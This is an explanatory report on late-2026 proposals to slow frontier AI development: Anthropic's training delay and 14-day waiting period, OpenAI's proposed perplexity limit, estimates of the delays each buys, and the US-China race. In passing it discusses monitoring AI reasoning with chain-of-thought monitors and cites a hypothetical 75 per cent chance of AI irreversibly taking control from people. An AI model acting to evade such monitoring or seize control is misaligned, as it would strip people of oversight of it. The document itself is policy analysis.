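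The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Anthropic already uses its models this way to some extent. METR, which studied the company from the inside between August and October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Amodei does not think AI can yet build its successor without people, but he expects it may be able to soon. A waiting period would give people time to study each model before it helps make the next.

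Suppose that three developers finish new models on 1 February, 10 April and 20 June 2027, and that each must wait 60 days before using its model for research. They can begin on 2 April, 9 June and 19 August, so the intervals between them stay the same. No developer has to abandon a training run or stop on a day that suits its rivals better. The developers do not need a common date, but they do need a common rule and have to trust each other to follow it.

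Waiting also costs less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days postpones the next model by

W(1 − 1/s) days.

With s at 1.5, a developer loses just under five days from a 14-day wait and 30 days from a 90-day wait. With s at 1.1, it loses little more than one day and about eight days, respectively. These losses add up from one model to the next if each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. A developer that adopts a 14-day wait alone therefore gives up little, even if it has no confidence in its rivals. Adopting a 90-day wait alone would be much harder, which is a good reason to seek a law for the longer period.

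The formula also shows that the rule slows development most when AI help is most powerful. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, made this point about a stricter version in July. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development might accept such a rule, because they would expect it to change little. The public would probably also get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build another, the reverse of what often happens now.

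A developer could evade the rule by dividing one large advance into updates that are each too small to count as a new frontier model, or by using an early version for research before declaring that training had ended. It could also label capability research as safety research, since much of the work serves both. AI Futures would have auditors examine what the models are actually doing. A related rule would reserve part of each company's computing power for safety. For that rule, AI Futures proposes that companies publish most of the results, because a company gains little from disguising capability research as safety work if its competitors can read it.

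Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic checks the 14-day period or records which jobs used a new model. An embedded evaluator could do both. This would be easier than confirming the training delay, because an evaluator who knows when a model finished training can look for it in the company's records for the next two weeks.

A legal waiting period would take longer to enact. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they could pass an AI bill but might meet resistance from the White House. President Trump could veto it. Anthropic's lobbying has also been less ambitious than the essay. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company was promoting in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an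 imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or use of any model that passes certain capability thresholds until its safeguards have caught up.

### How much time each measure buys

The day after the essay appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published estimates of how long these measures would delay two milestones, an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following medians.

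| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | no separate estimate |

The estimates for the 60- to 90-day period assume that it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, and Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The estimates for 14 days assume that developers follow the rule for as long as AI is taking over AI research. All these figures are midpoints of very wide ranges, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the longer waiting period is high.

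In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mostly because research continues. When the postponed run begins in January, it can use whatever Anthropic has learned since November. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay in capabilities. The estimate also leaves out the benefit Anthropic was seeking, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as they would have otherwise.

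The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In the formula above, if three successive models each sped up research by half, a 14-day wait for each would add up to a total delay of 14 days. That happens to equal Lifland's median for automating AI research, but the inputs here are invented and the real model is far more complicated.

AI Futures expects AI to greatly speed up its own development, and its estimates depend on that. Someone who expects a smaller speedup would predict a smaller delay from any waiting period. Lifland welcomed Anthropic's 14-day delay, partly as practice, but considers even 90 days too short.

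### A limit on how well models predict

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal sets no timetable. Developers would measure the level of capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

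Pachocki reports log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a long text that the model has not seen in training, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. The middle column below converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

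| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | over 45% | transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further transformative abilities, not yet known |

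Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He also warned that as early as 2027, AI could improve pretraining faster than researchers could improve their ability to monitor the results.

Under Pachocki's proposal, the limit would stay in place until researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The obligation would therefore start with a score and end with a research result. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

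A common limit stops the leading developer first. Suppose that three developers have scores of 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80, that each improves by lowering its score 0.01 a month, and that the limit is 0.70. The leader has to stop after four months, the next developer after seven and the last after ten. If researchers reach the milestone after 12 months, the leader has been idle for eight months and the last developer for only two. All three then resume with the same score, so the leader has lost its six-month lead over the last developer. If researchers reach the milestone after five months, the leader stops for one month and the others never stop.

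The order resembles the earlier example in which five developers stopped one after another, but the leader is in less danger here. As long as everyone respects the limit, rivals can catch up with the leader but not pass it. A single developer that breaks the limit is a greater threat. The leader therefore has the strongest reason to ask for proof that others are complying, while the developers behind it have the strongest reason to want a low limit.

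A perplexity limit would also solve part of the problem with the 2023 letter, which called for a pause on training anything "more powerful" than GPT-4 but gave no way to measure power beforehand. Developers track a model's perplexity during pretraining and can usually forecast the final score from smaller runs, so they could predict when a model would reach the limit. Tests for dangerous abilities may detect them only after a model has them.

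### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two models that predict text equally well can get different scores if their companies divide it into tokens differently. Suppose the values of −log p for a 1,000-byte file add up to 200 for each model, but the first company's software divides the file into 250 tokens and the second's into 300. The first model's log-perplexity is then 0.80 and the second's is 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop even though its model is no better.

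According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. One adjustment is to measure bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example score about 0.29 on this measure.

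The choice of text matters too. Pachocki measured OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code, which other developers cannot normally use. Microsoft got permission and reported a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, described this access as a special case and said the industry would need other test texts. If a test text is published, however, a company could train on it, deliberately or by accident.

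A more basic objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of his metric, because step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their scores. Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress, so a limit on perplexity alone could let a developer continue its most productive work.

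Commenters on Davidmanheim's post disagreed about how easily a company could cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman thought a developer could raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy, but thought most other measures were easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman also objected that research would continue under the limit. If researchers keep finding better methods while training stands still, a company could advance very quickly once the limit lifts. A rival that stole the methods could do so sooner.

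The milestone for lifting the limit is even less settled than the score. Pachocki did not say who would decide when monitoring is good enough. If each developer decides for itself, the limit lasts only until the least cautious one is satisfied. Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

For now, developers could publish their scores without agreeing on a limit. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to do so, and thinks that even scores comparable only within one company would show how fast that company is progressing. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, but has not named a specific alternative. It may also have a legal reason to wait. It is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky for a company that has just sold shares. The models of delayed messages do not include this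 kind of delay, in which a developer may be willing to share information but has to wait until its lawyers agree.

### What the other companies did

Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. These releases show that Google did not hold back finished models, but not whether it had a large training run under way in November.

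OpenAI had resumed training in October after its 11-day pause. The chart it published with Pachocki's essay includes GPT-6.2 and an internal model that scored even higher. The company was therefore not visibly slowing its pretraining when it proposed that everyone should eventually stop. It did, however, give something up by publishing figures that help competitors judge how far ahead it is.

Microsoft's score is the clearest example in these weeks of one company responding to another. Microsoft published it soon after OpenAI published its own, and Suleyman said that it supported OpenAI's effort. But the disclosure Microsoft copied only reveals some information and does not change its development plans.

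Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI appears to have announced a training delay, a waiting period or a perplexity score by early December. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued against an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he said companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. A company with that view might delay a model for its own reasons but has little interest in a shared schedule.

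A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They also proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Tech Trenches notes that the statement specifies no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

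The two announcements on 30 November added to the public agreement of September but did not put the companies on one schedule. Anthropic had stopped one run for its own reasons, while OpenAI favoured a later limit that would apply to everybody. Anthropic would have needed to give a starting date in advance and name what OpenAI should stop if it had wanted OpenAI to join its delay. For Anthropic to accept OpenAI's limit, the companies first need a score that both can measure.

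### Slowing down with China behind

These measures all apply to American companies, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Amodei estimates that the American lead is usually six to 12 months. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down without giving up the lead, and protecting the lead by other means.

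InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the United States to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres over the internet. He also wants companies to guard their weights and research secrets better and to make distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) harder. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on export controls and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

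Lifland's estimates suggest how much of the lead a waiting period would use up. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a two-month delay to the automation of AI research would use up between a sixth and a third of it. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of white-collar work would use up between 29 and 83 per cent. The waiting period would therefore fit within Amodei's estimate of the lead, but in the worst case it would leave about a month. Amodei's argument also depends on the lead being real, but the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones.

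The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down only as much as the American lead allows is not enough. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

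In July, the group had used hypothetical numbers to show how much risk might remain without China's cooperation. It supposed that developing AI at full speed carried a 75 per cent chance that AI would irreversibly take control from people, and that strict American regulation might reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. Anybody who believes numbers like these will find Amodei's plan inadequate. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small, so for him a shorter slowdown may be enough. Much of the disagreement about China comes from their different views of how hard the safety problem is.

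A pause before any agreement would leave the United States exposed, as the Soviet Union was when it halted nuclear testing in March 1958, but a country with a lead can stay paused longer than one that is level with its rival. If the lead is six months and the rival's speed does not change, the country has six months to get an answer before the rival catches up. It would have to resume earlier if it could not tell how fast the rival was moving.

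Trump and other opponents of a slowdown argue that any American delay helps China. In September he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. If Chinese companies are unaffected, the argument is correct, since a six-week American delay shortens the lead by six weeks. The lead shrinks by less if Chinese progress depends on American work. AI Futures points out that slower American development leaves Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and fewer advances to steal. If half of their progress came from such sources, a six-week delay would reduce the lead by roughly three weeks. Nobody has a reliable figure for that share, and better security at American companies would lower it.

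China's reaction to Amodei's first essay shows one difficulty of combining a slowdown with export controls. A spokesman for its foreign ministry called for cooperation and objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* read the essay as a plan to contain China. A larger American lead makes it safer for American companies to wait, but the measures that protect it may make China less willing to agree to anything.

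*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a joint pause in which the United States and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years and use elaborate methods to prevent cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's picture of world leaders setting aside politics and greed to a fairy tale. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms control negotiators, also consider a treaty unlikely. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that one reason is the need for Senate approval. The brothers expect that only a deadly AI accident would push the two presidents into a direct deal, and they warn that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown does not exist yet. They would prepare enforcement tools now, because there would be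 no time to develop them after an accident.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praised in his second essay. Axios reported at the time that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. No agreement to limit training or release had emerged by early December. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other about a dangerous model within hours, but neither has promised to stop anything in response.
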